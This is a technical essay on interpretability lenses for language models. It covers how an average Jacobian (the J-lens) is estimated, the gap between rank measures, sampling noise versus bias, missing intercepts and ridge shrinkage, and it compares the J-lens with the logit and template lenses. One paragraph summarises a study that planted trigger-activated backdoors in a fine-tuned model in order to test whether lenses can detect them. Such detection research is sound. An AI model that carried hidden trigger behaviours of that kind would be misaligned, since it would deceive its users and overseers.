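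One study computed 768 Jacobians, from the middle layer to the last, for each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In a plot of the 100 largest singular values, those of the average Jacobian, J, did not resemble those of the individual Jacobians. A researcher therefore can't infer the conditioning of J from a few prompts, or the behavior of a single prompt's Jacobian from J.

Averaging over positions can also raise the gain of some directions. The residual path runs within one position, so it contributes an identity matrix only where the nudge and its effect are at the same position. The recipe for computing J sums over target positions, so it includes that identity once and adds the effects on later positions, of which there are 63.5 on average in a 128-token sequence. If a nudge along some direction shifts 60 later positions by 0.15 each, always the same way, that direction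 gains 9 on top of the 1 it gets from the residual path. This could explain how some directions in GPT-2 medium reach ten times the gain of that path, although the singular values alone can't confirm it.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured how much a nudge at one position affects later positions. An AI agent ran the experiments largely on its own. Across six open models, at most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3 to 6 percent did in the deepest layers. The identity should therefore dominate J in those layers, while in earlier layers many small effects on later positions have more chance to add up.

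### Is J low-rank or nearly full-rank?

Published measurements seem to disagree. In GPT-2 medium, capturing 90 percent of the spectral variance of J takes 562 to 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. By that measure, J is nearly full-rank, and compressing it would save little computation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* plots how many dimensions capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors (the rows of W_U J) at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number is small through roughly the first third of the network. It rises sharply at about 38 percent of the depth, where the vectors begin to span most of the residual stream, and rises again in the last few layers as J approaches the identity.

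The same change appears when the J-lens is compared with the logit lens. In the first third of the network, a token's J-lens vector is nearly orthogonal to its logit-lens vector, because the J-lens vectors are confined to a small subspace and the logit-lens vectors are not. Over roughly the next 20 percent of the depth, the average cosine similarity rises from near zero to about 0.7. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain little content that could be put into words or the J-lens fails to resolve that content.

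Between these extremes, Elie found that the J-lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens occupy 200 to 600 effective directions in the middle layers of open models. The maps in Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) are at the low end. Golden freezes the attention weights, normalization factors and gates inside each layer at their values for a given prompt. The resulting map is linear in the input vectors and reproduces the model's final state with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Across six model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, Golden found these maps to be extremely low-rank. The dimensionality of the map from the input to a given layer fell steadily with the layer's depth. For Llama 3.2 3B, Fernando and Guitchounts put Golden's figure at about 1 to 3.

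Golden's maps differ from J in three ways. They start at the input rather than at an intermediate layer, so they pass through more layers. Each is computed for one prompt and is exact only for that prompt, so no averaging has altered its spectrum. And because they freeze attention and gating, they leave out how these would respond to a small change in the input, which a true Jacobian includes. Their low rank is good evidence that the computation on a single prompt uses few directions, but weak evidence about the rank of J.

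Model size may also account for part of the disagreement. Ostrow and colleagues compared the 50 strongest directions of J in their four models and found that the size and consistency of their effects fell off much more steeply in Qwen3-14B, the largest. GPT-2 medium is far smaller than any of the four. The steeper drop in one large model doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that the nearly full-rank result may not carry over to current systems.

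### One spectrum, five numbers

The researchers would have reported different ranks even for the same matrix, because they used different measures. For example, an invented J has 1,024 singular values, of which ten equal 10, 1,013 equal 1, and one is very small. The table gives five common summaries of this J for two choices of the smallest value.

| Measure | Definition | Smallest value 0.1 | Smallest value 0.001 |
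|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent energy count | Fewest σᵢ² that add up to 90 percent of the total | 822 | 822 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of σᵢ² in the total | 204 | 204 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴ | 40 | 40 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 20 | 20 |
| Condition number | σ₁ / σ_min | 100 | 10,000 |

The example matrix's count of 822 falls within the range for GPT-2 medium, but its stable rank, the measure Golden uses, is 20. So "nearly full-rank" and "low-rank" can both be fair descriptions of the same matrix. A high energy count is also compatible with a few dominant directions. In GPT-2 medium, a count of 562 would correspond to about 36 directions with a gain of 10, and a count of 858 to about 6, if all the other gains were 1.

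The first four measures barely depend on the smallest singular value, whereas the condition number depends on it directly. Researchers therefore cannot use those four measures to judge whether J is safe to invert. A condition number of 10,000 does not show that J is low-rank, since a single weak direction among 1,024 is enough to produce it.

The most useful thing to publish for J is the full list of singular values at each layer, on a logarithmic scale and with the numerical precision stated. The same list for several individual prompts should accompany it to show what averaging has changed, as should the list for W_U J, which determines the ranked words. Separate lists for effects at the same position and at later positions would show how much of J comes from the residual path. The corresponding list for Σ should state how many tokens were used to compute it. Publishing that list with and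 without the opening positions, and before and after rescaling the coordinates, would let readers tell an outlier from a set of near-duplicates.

The smallest singular values in any such list also need an error estimate. Suppose the true J had many singular values of zero, and sampling added independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each entry of the 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. By random matrix theory, the largest singular value of the errors alone would be about 2 × 0.001 × √1,024, or 0.064. The estimated J would appear to have full rank, and any singular value below about 0.064 could be pure noise.

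## How much of the error is bias and how much is sampling noise?

Averaging over more text reduces the sampling error in J, but it does not reduce two other errors. The average Jacobian can differ from W, the best linear predictor of the final state, and the later layers can be nonlinear in ways that no linear map can capture. For example, if h is a single standard Gaussian variable and the later layers compute y = h², then J and W are both zero, and neither captures any of the variation in y. More prompts would not reduce this error, and neither would a penalty that shrinks the map.

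### Comparing two halves of the data

Nobody can compare an estimate of J with the true J, because computing the true J would take unlimited text. But a researcher can split the prompts into two groups with no text in common and compute a Jacobian from each. If N_A and N_B are the two sampling errors, then

J_A − J_B = (J + N_A) − (J + N_B) = N_A − N_B

Subtracting the estimates of J from two halves of the data cancels the true J and leaves only noise. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the squared size of the difference is on average twice that of either error. The average of the two estimates, which is the matrix one would use, has an error about half as large as the difference. The split has to be by document, because positions within one passage share a context and their errors are correlated.

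In measurements on GPT-2 medium with 128-token Wikipedia passages, the relative error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Layer 4 is about four times as noisy as layer 20, so it needs about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

One likely reason is that the effect of an early nudge depends more on context. Ostrow and colleagues define the context coherence of a direction, ρ, as the length of the average response to a nudge divided by the average length of the responses. Suppose that each prompt's response has the same length. The relative error of the average is then

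√(1 − ρ²) / (ρ√n)

With 100 prompts, this is 5 percent for a direction with ρ = 0.9 and 99 percent for one with ρ = 0.1. Averaging weakens the inconsistent directions, as intended, but what remains of them is mostly noise. A small change at an early layer passes through more layers in which the context can redirect its effect, which probably lowers ρ.

Split-half comparisons suggest that sampling noise is small for larger models. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public set of Jacobians, warns that the residual path adds an identity matrix to every J, which makes even unrelated models look similar. An untrained Olmo with random weights has a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the trained one, but only 0.008 after the identity is subtracted. Two separate samples of 25 documents from the same checkpoint score 0.9870. If their errors are independent and equally large, noise accounts for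 1.3 percent of the squared size of each estimate, so the error is about 11 percent as large as the signal. By the 1/√n rule, it would be about 6 percent with 100 documents and 2 percent with 1,000.

*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters. Lenses fitted on separate halves of the 250 prompts have a median centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.997 across layers. CKA measures similarity by comparing how the token directions in each lens relate to one another. Elie obtained about the same score for two independent fits of one model, and 0.5 to 0.7 for different models at matching depths.

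However, CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values of the token-direction matrix, so a direction with a gain of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as one with a gain of 1. The high scores therefore show that the strong directions are stable, but they are almost no evidence about the weak ones. Neither measure can detect bias, because the bias is the same in both halves.

### How many prompts are enough?

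Gurnee and colleagues tested how much text the J-lens needs by varying the number of 128-token sequences from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each lens on how well it recovered intermediate concepts and on how much removing its directions disturbed the output. The J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 sequences, and more text improved it modestly. According to *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the suggested number of prompts in the J-lens reference software is roughly 100.

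Each sequence supplies a full matrix of slopes, averaged over its positions, so even ten sequences can give a useful estimate of a matrix with millions of entries. If Sonnet 4.5 were as noisy as Olmo, ten sequences would leave an error of about 18 percent. That is small compared with the difference between the J-lens and the logit lens, whose vectors for the same token point in clearly different directions through the early and middle layers. Outperforming the other lenses is therefore only weak evidence that J has been estimated accurately.

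*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) had already found that average Jacobians need few examples. It used a separate linear map for each of 47 relations to approximate how GPT-J gets from a subject to a fact about it, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. An average Jacobian from eight examples, plus a constant, matched the model's answer more often than a regression fitted to eight examples. A regression gets only one input-output pair from each example, so eight examples leave a map with thousands of input dimensions almost entirely undetermined.

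More text doesn't fix a lens that fails for reasons other than sampling noise. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* fitted GPT-2 small with 30 sequences and then with 150, which should have cut the noise by a factor of 2.2, but the results hardly changed. On 60 held-out prompts, the J-lens still ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, with median ranks above 9,000 in the first three. By contrast, leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. Those positions evidently distort the average in the same way in every sample, so adding sequences makes the average more precise without removing the distortion.

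### Mean or median?

Sampling noise falls as 1/√n, but its size at a given n depends on whether a few samples dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues report that Jacobians from individual positions and prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of average to matter. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of the pairs accounts for most of the total. This concentration increases with depth.

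Suppose one entry of the Jacobian is 100 on 1 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its true mean is 1. With 100 prompts, the standard error is also about 1, and there is a 37 percent chance that the entry is 0 on every prompt in the sample. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is still 0.31. The overall error of J can be small even when entries like this one are very poorly estimated, and they might belong to a rare concept that an investigator cares about.

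The median is much steadier in this example, but it is 0 however much text one collects. A rule that discards outliers could also remove the only prompts that show the effect. Both methods reduce noise by estimating something other than the average slope, so they introduce bias. Unlike the mean, a median taken separately for each entry also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, taking the median and rotating back generally gives a different matrix.

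Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes for Sonnet 4.5, each with the mean and the median. The variants they describe include leaving out positions with unusually long activations and prompts with unusually large Jacobians. Results were fairly consistent, though the mean with slopes taken at the second-to-last layer was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to be a serious problem for the lens's average performance on these tests. The 1/√n decline in error in GPT-2 medium also suggests that its tails are not extreme, since the error would fall more slowly if the variance were infinite.

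### The gap between J and the best linear map

Yan and colleagues estimated the bias at each layer of Qwen3-8B. To match what J describes, they let y be the final-layer state averaged over the current and later positions. They distinguish two parts. The first is the curvature error, which is the mean squared error that remains when W, with the best constant, predicts y. The second is the gap W − J, which their theory attributes to non-Gaussian activations, because Stein's lemma makes the two maps equal in the Gaussian case. They add the parts as follows:

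total = curvature error + ‖W − J‖²

‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both parts fall as the source layer approaches the final layer. Yan and colleagues report that the measured total supports their theory and attribute the lens's failure in early layers to the large biases there.

The terms in the sum have different units. The curvature error is a squared distance in y, while the second term is the square of a slope, measured as distance in y per unit of h. Recording the activations h in units ten times larger makes their values ten times smaller and the entries of J and W ten times larger. The predictions stay the same, but the second term becomes 100 times larger.

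To get a consistent total, let E = W − J, and let μ and ȳ be the means of h and y. Suppose that J has the best constant available, so that it predicts ȳ + J(h − μ). Its error is

y − ȳ − J(h − μ) = [y − ȳ − W(h − μ)] + E(h − μ)

The bracket is the residual of the regression. It is uncorrelated with h, because otherwise a different W would predict better. When one squares the error and averages it, the product of the two parts therefore vanishes, which leaves

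mean squared error = curvature error + trace(E Σ Eᵀ)

The trace is the average squared length of E(h − μ). It weights the gap along each direction by how much activations vary there, whereas ‖E‖² weights all directions equally. The two are equal if Σ is the identity matrix, but they generally differ otherwise.

In the earlier cubing example, W = 1 and J = 0.3. The curvature error is zero because W predicts every observed output exactly. The gap between W and J is 0.7 and the variance of h is 0.1, so the true mean squared error of J is 0.7² × 0.1 = 0.049. Yan and colleagues' formula gives 0.49, ten times the true value. In general, the ratio of the weighted to the unweighted term can lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest variance of h along any direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has an outlier coordinate, the largest variance is at least 1,900 times the smallest.

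The unweighted norm is also more sensitive to noise in W, because regression noise has variance proportional to 1/τ² along a direction where the activations have variance τ². In the earlier example of two nearly identical coordinates, the activation variances were 1.98 and 0.02. The noise contribution to the unweighted squared norm is therefore proportional to 1/1.98 + 1/0.02 ≈ 50.5, of which 50 comes from the low-variance direction. With the weighting, each direction contributes 1. Unless the regression used a lot of text, much of a large ‖W − J‖² could be sampling noise in W rather than bias in J.

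With this correction, the gap may or may not still decline towards the final layers. Activations usually grow with depth, which would make the weighted gap fall more slowly than the unweighted one. The reported match with measurements only weakly supports the uncorrected sum, because two quantities that both fall with depth can look alike even if the formula connecting them is wrong.

Both terms also include effects of other positions, because y in a real model depends on those positions as well as on h. The "curvature" error includes the part of their contribution that is not predictable from h, even if every later layer is linear, and E includes the predictable part, which is the omitted-variable bias.

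### Is the gap an error?

The gap is an error if the lens is supposed to reproduce the final state, but it may be an advantage for recovering intermediate concepts. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that the concepts that regression adds are undesirable, because an investigator wants to know what the residual stream contains at that point.

*How to track your tangent space* also provides evidence against treating J as a poor estimate of W. In its experiments, much of the lens's explanatory power came from the part of each Jacobian off the surface of natural activations, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that the part along the surface would dominate the lens's signal. In later layers, especially in the Qwen and Llama models, averaging also shrinks the part along the surface more than the part off it.

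If activations lay on a sphere around the origin, for instance, h would be perpendicular to the sphere's surface. The lens multiplies J by the whole of h, so it would rely on J's slopes in the direction off the surface. Pulling J towards W could remove those slopes.

### The missing intercept

The derivation above gave J a constant that the J-lens does not have. The lens computes

Jh = J(h − μ) + Jμ

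The second term, Jμ, is the same for every input at a given layer. A linear approximation of the final state would use ȳ instead, so leaving out the intercept adds ‖ȳ − Jμ‖² to the mean squared error. More text doesn't reduce this bias either.

Suppose Jμ adds 5 to the score of "the" and 0 to the score of "Mars", while on one prompt J(h − μ) adds 3 to "Mars" and 0 to "the". The lens ranks "the" first. It will do so on every prompt where J(h − μ) favors another word over "the" by less than 5, and a reader could mistake "the" for something the model is computing. Subtracting μ from h before applying J would rank "Mars" first. But if ȳ also favors "the" by 5, the original order is the right one for predicting the output, so the best constant depends on what the lens is used for.

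Constants can strongly affect rankings. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed vector to every readout, and in GPT-2 small the token scores this vector produces have a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. When *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* removed the vector, the median rank of the correct token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Unlike Jμ, which is specific to the J-lens, this vector is common to both lenses, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

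Hernandez and colleagues included an intercept, which they set to the average of the output minus the Jacobian times the input. They concluded that both the Jacobian and the intercept are necessary, but the comparisons they cite remove either the Jacobian alone or both terms, not the intercept alone. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tests removing only the intercept on GPT-J and Llama-7B. For some relations, such as those between forms of a word, the average Jacobian alone does nearly as well as it does with an intercept. Both works fit a separate map for each relation, where inputs resemble each other, so neither shows how much omitting the intercept matters for a lens that averages over all kinds of text.

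Adding an intercept makes the overall scale of J matter. Without one, the normalization cancels any common factor, including the factor of 64.5 from summing over later positions instead of averaging. With the intercept ȳ − Jμ, the readout becomes ȳ + J(h − μ), and a J that is 64.5 times too large would swamp ȳ. Even correctly averaged slopes may have the wrong scale. Hernandez and colleagues found that their Jacobians underestimated how much the output changes, and multiplied them by a constant greater than 1. Subtracting μ without adding ȳ avoids the problem, because the normalization still cancels the scale of J(h − μ).

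Sampling noise also affects the constant term Jμ. If N is the error in the estimate of J, every readout contains the same unwanted vector Nμ. When μ has a large norm, this vector can favor the same wrong words on every prompt, which makes noise look like a stable finding. Estimating J separately on each half of the data and decoding μ with both estimates would reveal these words, because they would differ between the halves. Words that appear in both decodings come from the true Jμ.

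### What more text can repair at each depth

Sampling noise was highest in the early layers in the GPT-2 medium measurements, and bias was highest there in the analysis of Qwen3-8B. More text would therefore remove the most noise in these layers but may improve their readout the least. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post that proposes a modified lens, suggests that errors build up as the gradient passes back through the layers. If so, the errors arise because the slopes fail to describe larger changes, since backpropagation computes the slopes themselves almost exactly. Averaging over more prompts would then converge on the same unhelpful map. More text would also not help if the early layers hold little that could be put into words.

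In the middle layers, 10 to 100 prompts seem to be enough to estimate the strong, consistent directions, judging by Sonnet 4.5 and Olmo. Larger samples mainly improve directions whose effects are rare or vary with context, so an investigator looking for one unusual concept has more reason to use 1,000 prompts than someone reporting average scores. Close to the output, J approaches the identity and both bias and sampling noise tend to be small, so adding prompts helps little.

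A researcher can estimate when adding more text will bring little improvement. If the squared sampling noise is c²/n, where n is the amount of text, and the squared bias is b², the two are equal at n = c²/b². Doubling the text from there reduces their sum by only a quarter, and each further doubling reduces it by a smaller share. Both quantities should be weighted by Σ in the same way so that their units match. This comparison also helps explain why a penalty works. If lenses fitted on two halves of the text already agree closely, including along the weak directions, any improvement from the penalty cannot come mainly from reducing sampling noise.

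## Does ridge shrinkage make a readout more faithful?

"Ridge" can refer to three operations on these readouts. Two fit the regression map W with a penalty, one pulling W towards zero and the other towards the identity. The third adds a multiple of the identity matrix to a finished J. All three formulas contain λI, but they affect the list of words differently, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

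### Three operations with one name

Subtract the means from h and y, so that only their variation remains. Ridge towards zero minimizes E‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖W‖². Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W(Σ + λI) = C, and therefore

W = C(Σ + λI)⁻¹

Ridge towards the identity penalizes ‖W − I‖² instead. The derivative now gives W(Σ + λI) = C + λI, so

W = (C + λI)(Σ + λI)⁻¹

Subtracting I from both sides shows what this map does:

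W − I = (C − Σ)(Σ + λI)⁻¹

If y is the final state at the same position, y − h is what the later layers add to the residual stream, and C − Σ is its covariance with h. Ridge towards the identity is therefore ordinary ridge regression of the later layers' contribution on h. In a direction where h has variance τ², it multiplies the unpenalized estimate's difference from the identity by τ²/(τ² + λ). *DART* (2026), a paper on video generation, derives the same factor for a penalty that pulls towards a nonzero starting point.

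The matrix J + λI comes from a different problem, which is to find a matrix M that is close to both J and the identity. Minimizing ‖M − J‖² + λ‖M − I‖² gives

M = (J + λI)/(1 + λ)

and the final normalization cancels the factor 1/(1 + λ). Σ does not appear in this problem, so the pull towards the identity is equally strong in well-measured and badly measured directions.

The three operations also have different limits as λ grows. The regression maps in the table have an unpenalized intercept, so they predict ȳ + W(h − μ), where μ and ȳ are the means of h and y.

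| Map | Weight on the target in a direction with variance τ² | Vector decoded when λ is very large |
|---|---|---|
| C(Σ + λI)⁻¹ | λ/(τ² + λ) | ȳ, which gives the same words for every input |
| (C + λI)(Σ + λI)⁻¹ | λ/(τ² + λ) | h + (ȳ − μ), the logit lens with a constant added |
| J + λI | λ/(1 + λ) | h, the plain logit lens |

Belrose and colleagues describe a readout that has the same form as the one in the middle row and uses a learned constant. They call it a halfway step between the logit lens and the tuned lens.

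### What ridge does to a badly measured direction

An example with three directions shows the effect of the penalty. The activations have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 in these directions, and the true map is the identity, so the correct gain is 1 in every direction. Sampling noise makes each of the three covariances between y and h too large by 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the estimated gains are as follows.

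| Variance of h | No penalty | Ridge towards zero | Ridge towards the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0005 | 0.9995 | 1.0005 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

In the weakest direction, the unpenalized estimate of 6 consists of 1 unit of signal and 5 units of noise. Ridge shrinkage towards zero multiplies both by 0.01/0.11, which leaves about 0.09 units of signal and 0.45 of noise. The noise is still five times the signal, so the penalty has not made this direction any more informative.

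The penalty does keep the weakest direction from dominating the others. For an activation with a component of 1 along each direction, the weakest direction supplies 94 percent of the squared length of the output without a penalty, and largely determines the list of words. Ridge towards zero reduces its share to 13 percent, which is below the correct share of a third. The words that depend on the two well-measured directions become more accurate, while those that depend on the weakest one mostly drop down the list, whether or not they should.

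A smaller λ would preserve more of the signal. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering models by editing their activations, proves a bound on the error that such a penalty introduces. For one row of W, the bound is λ/(m(m + λ)) times the length of the corresponding row of C, where m is the smallest nonzero variance. For the weakest direction in the example, the bound is 0.91, exactly the signal that ridge removes. To keep the bound low, λ has to be well below 0.01. But with λ = 0.001, the noise in that direction is still 4.5. No value of λ preserves the signal there and removes the noise, because ridge multiplies both by the same factor.

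Ridge towards the identity looks better in the table only because the identity is the right answer in this example. If the later layers instead erased the weakest direction, its correct gain would be 0. The same noise would then give an estimate of 5 without a penalty, 0.45 with ridge towards zero and 1.36 with ridge towards the identity. The identity target contributes 0.91 of that 1.36, so the readout would display content that the model had removed.

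### Adding the identity blends two lenses

Applying J + λI to an activation gives Jh + λh. Since the normalization ignores the overall scale, the result is the same as for

(1/(1 + λ)) Jh + (λ/(1 + λ)) h

This is a weighted average of the vector that the J-lens decodes and the one that the logit lens decodes. The logit lens gets half the weight when λ = 1 and three quarters when λ = 3.

These weights apply before the normalization, so the influence of each lens also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If Jh is ten times as long as h, the logit lens contributes only an eleventh of the combined length at λ = 1. The length of Jh depends on whether the software sums or averages the slopes over later positions, which changes it by a factor of 64.5 for 128-token sequences. Adding λ = 1 to the summed matrix is therefore equivalent to adding λ = 0.016 to the averaged one, so a value of λ means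 little unless the author also states which matrix was used.

Adding λI to J usually raises the weak directions of J relative to the strong ones, whereas ridge regression shrinks the weak directions of Σ relative to the strong ones. For example, if J multiplies three directions by 10, 1 and 0.1, then J + I multiplies them by 11, 2 and 1.1, and the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest falls from 100 to 10.

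The improvement in conditioning isn't guaranteed. Σ is a covariance matrix, so its eigenvalues are never negative and adding λI increases all of them. J has no such restriction. If the later layers reverse a direction v and halve it, then Jv = −0.5v, and

(J + λI)v = (λ − 0.5)v

At λ = 0.5 the direction disappears from the readout, and the previously invertible matrix becomes singular. At λ = 1 the direction reappears with the opposite sign, so a word that the J-lens pushed down the list because of v now moves up. The J-lens and the logit lens give such a direction opposite signs, and λ determines which sign the readout uses.

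### The experiment on GPT-2 medium

The GPT-2 medium experiment, in which the plain J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens, also tested J + λI directly. Increasing λ steadily raised agreement with the model's next token at every layer. At layer 12 of 24, agreement reached 0.294 with J + λI, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

The write-up attributes the plain lens's poor score to the few high-gain directions of J that favor grammar and punctuation. In the earlier example, one such direction had a gain of 10 and supplied 92 percent of the decoded squared length. Adding λ = 1 lowers that share to 77 percent, and λ = 5 lowers it to 41 percent. The blend therefore makes a few directions less dominant without removing them.

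Most of the result is weaker than it appears, because the blend approaches the logit lens as λ grows. If the logit lens is the better predictor of the next token, agreement has to rise overall, and the improvement may only show that using less of J helps. The score at layer 12 is more interesting because it exceeds the logit lens's score of 0.275. A large enough λ must bring the score at that layer back down to 0.275, so the steady rise cannot continue there.

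The margin at layer 12 is 0.019, and some of the samples in this work contained only 32 items. With 32 independent yes-or-no trials, a proportion near 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.08, four times the margin. Neither score is a multiple of 1/32, so each item probably contributed several predictions, which would make the standard error smaller. Even so, layer 12 is one favorable layer out of many, in one small model.

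GPT-2 is also a model on which the logit lens does unusually well. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens beat the logit lens at only one of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where their median ranks (220 and 221) were too close for the difference to matter. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The logit lens led by 5.0 nats (units of log-probability) one position ahead and by 7.3 nats five positions ahead. On this model, moving a readout towards the logit lens is likely to improve almost any measure of output agreement.

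Output agreement is only one kind of faithfulness, and the GPT-2 medium experiment did not test causal effects or the recovery of intermediate concepts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens agrees least with the next token but recovers intermediate concepts best. Adding the identity there would probably raise agreement but could also lower the rank of concepts such as "Mars". *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial that fits J for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, also treats next-token agreement and reading intermediate states as different goals.

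Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare the J-lens and the logit lens on a task that doesn't depend on the next token. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviors switched on by a particular trigger in the prompt. They then decoded the main directions of the weight change with each lens and checked how high a word naming the hidden behavior ranked. Within single layers, the J-lens gave a better median rank than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined the layers, the J-lens rarely did better, because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them. A blend of the two lenses might suppress those words, but it would give up some of the advantage within layers. The best λ for this task may differ from the best λ for predicting GPT-2's next token.

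### Is the improvement a reduction in noise?

The usual argument for shrinkage is that it reduces sampling error by more than the bias it adds. For J + λI, one can work out how much shrinkage this argument supports. Let the estimate be J + E, where the sampling error E averages to zero. Let N be the average squared size of E, and let D = ‖J − I‖² be the squared distance between the true J and the identity. A blend that gives weight w to the identity has the error

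(1 − w)(J + E) + wI − J = (1 − w)E + w(I − J)

When one squares this and averages over samples, the product of the two terms vanishes, because E averages to zero. The expected squared error is

(1 − w)²N + w²D

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = N/(N + D)

which corresponds to λ = N/D. If the sampling error is a tenth as large as the distance to the identity, then N/D = 0.01 and the best weight is about 1 percent. As the amount of text grows, N goes to zero and so does the best weight. D does not change.

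Two independent estimates of J are enough to measure this weight. Once the identity is subtracted from each, their cosine similarity is about D/(N + D), which is one minus the best weight. For the public Jacobians of Olmo 3 7B, two samples of 25 documents had a similarity of 0.987. If the identity was subtracted before that figure was computed, the best weight is 1.3 percent with 25 documents and about 0.03 percent with 1,000. At λ = 1, the weight is 50 percent. Noise could justify a weight that large only if N equaled D, which would make the similarity 0.5.

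A large weight can also be correct when D is small, as it is near the output, where J approaches the identity. But the two lenses then give nearly the same list, so blending them makes little difference.

The blend also does not act like noise reduction, which would leave stable directions alone and shrink those that differ between samples. With λ = 1, after the division by 1 + λ, a gain of 10 becomes 5.5 and a gain of 0.5 becomes 0.75. The strongest direction changes most, even though split-half comparisons suggest it is among the most stable.

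On GPT-2 small, using five times as much text barely changed the J-lens's results, so sampling noise does not appear to cause its poor performance. The same is probably true of GPT-2 medium. Repeating the blending experiment with J fitted on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 passages would test this directly. If the improvement came from noise reduction, the best λ would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of passages. If the best λ stays the same, J has converged and the blend improves the score because it estimates a different quantity.

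That quantity has a simple interpretation. With J summed over later positions, J = I + A, where the identity is the path that bypasses the later layers and A contains every effect that passes through them. Then

J + λI = (1 + λ)(I + A/(1 + λ))

so the blend reduces the later layers' effects by a common factor relative to the direct path. This is a reasonable adjustment for predicting the next token. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging over later positions acts as a low-pass filter: it retains effects that stay steady from token to token, such as the topic of a document, and weakens those that change quickly, such as the type of word. The next token depends on both, and the direct path carries the current position's information without this averaging. But the model uses its later layers to compute, and an investigator who wants to know what an activation does through those layers has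 no obvious reason to reduce their effects.

### Ridge in Anthropic's template lens

A production-scale readout already uses ridge towards zero. The template lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces for words that span several tokens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. Averaging the activations at the end of those passages gives a vector μ_w, and the word's template is

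t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where Σ and μ are the covariance and mean over the passages for all the words. To score a word, the lens takes the dot product of its template with the activation.

The formula is ridge regression in another form. Let y be 1 when the next word is w and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of passages with y = 1. The covariance of y with h is E[yh] − pμ = p(μ_w − μ), so ridge regression that shrinks the weights towards zero gives p times the template. The template lens therefore shows how a ridge readout performs. However, Gurnee and colleagues do not compare different values of λ, so their results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

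The template lens and the J-lens were tested on 126 prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, by counting how often the concept appeared among the top ten words. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but declined sharply as the concepts grew longer, while the template lens stayed roughly constant. On a prompt that requires the model to think of photosynthesis, for example, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, but the J-lens's best result was the fragment "phot". The causal tests showed the same pattern across 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with multi-token words. Exchanging the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

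On single-token concepts, where the two methods can be compared fairly, neither was clearly better. On the new prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swapping. On an older set of 50 single-token concepts, it was modestly better at reading and worse at swapping. A ridge-regularized map can therefore recover intermediate concepts and identify directions with causal effects about as well as J does.

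The template lens also has three failures that are less common or absent in J. It sometimes gives the final answer too early, and no ridge penalty can remove that bias. At the final layer, the word the model went on to produce was in the lens's top ten only 67 percent of the time, even though the test included only words in the lens's vocabulary. A small set of words also ranked near the top on many transcripts to which they had no apparent connection. Gurnee and colleagues delete these words from the vocabulary, which they consider effective but unprincipled.

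The recurring words may come from noise or from a missing constant. With a few hundred passages per word, and several million in total, Σ is probably well estimated. But each μ_w averages only a few hundred activations, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ enlarges its error along directions where activations hardly vary. A larger λ would shrink the resulting oversized templates. The missing constant could also be the cause, because a word whose template has a large dot product with μ gets a high score on every input. Standard linear discriminant analysis would correct this by subtracting a separate constant for each word, whereas a larger λ would do so only by chance. Recomputing the templates from two separate halves of the passages would help distinguish these causes, since words that recur because of noise should differ between the halves.

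### Why the tuned lens stays close to the identity

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens does better than the logit lens because of its constant b, and its matrix A has almost no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. The two lenses' vectors for the same word also have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in these layers, but this is weak evidence on its own, because it allows for a perpendicular change about half as long as the original vector.

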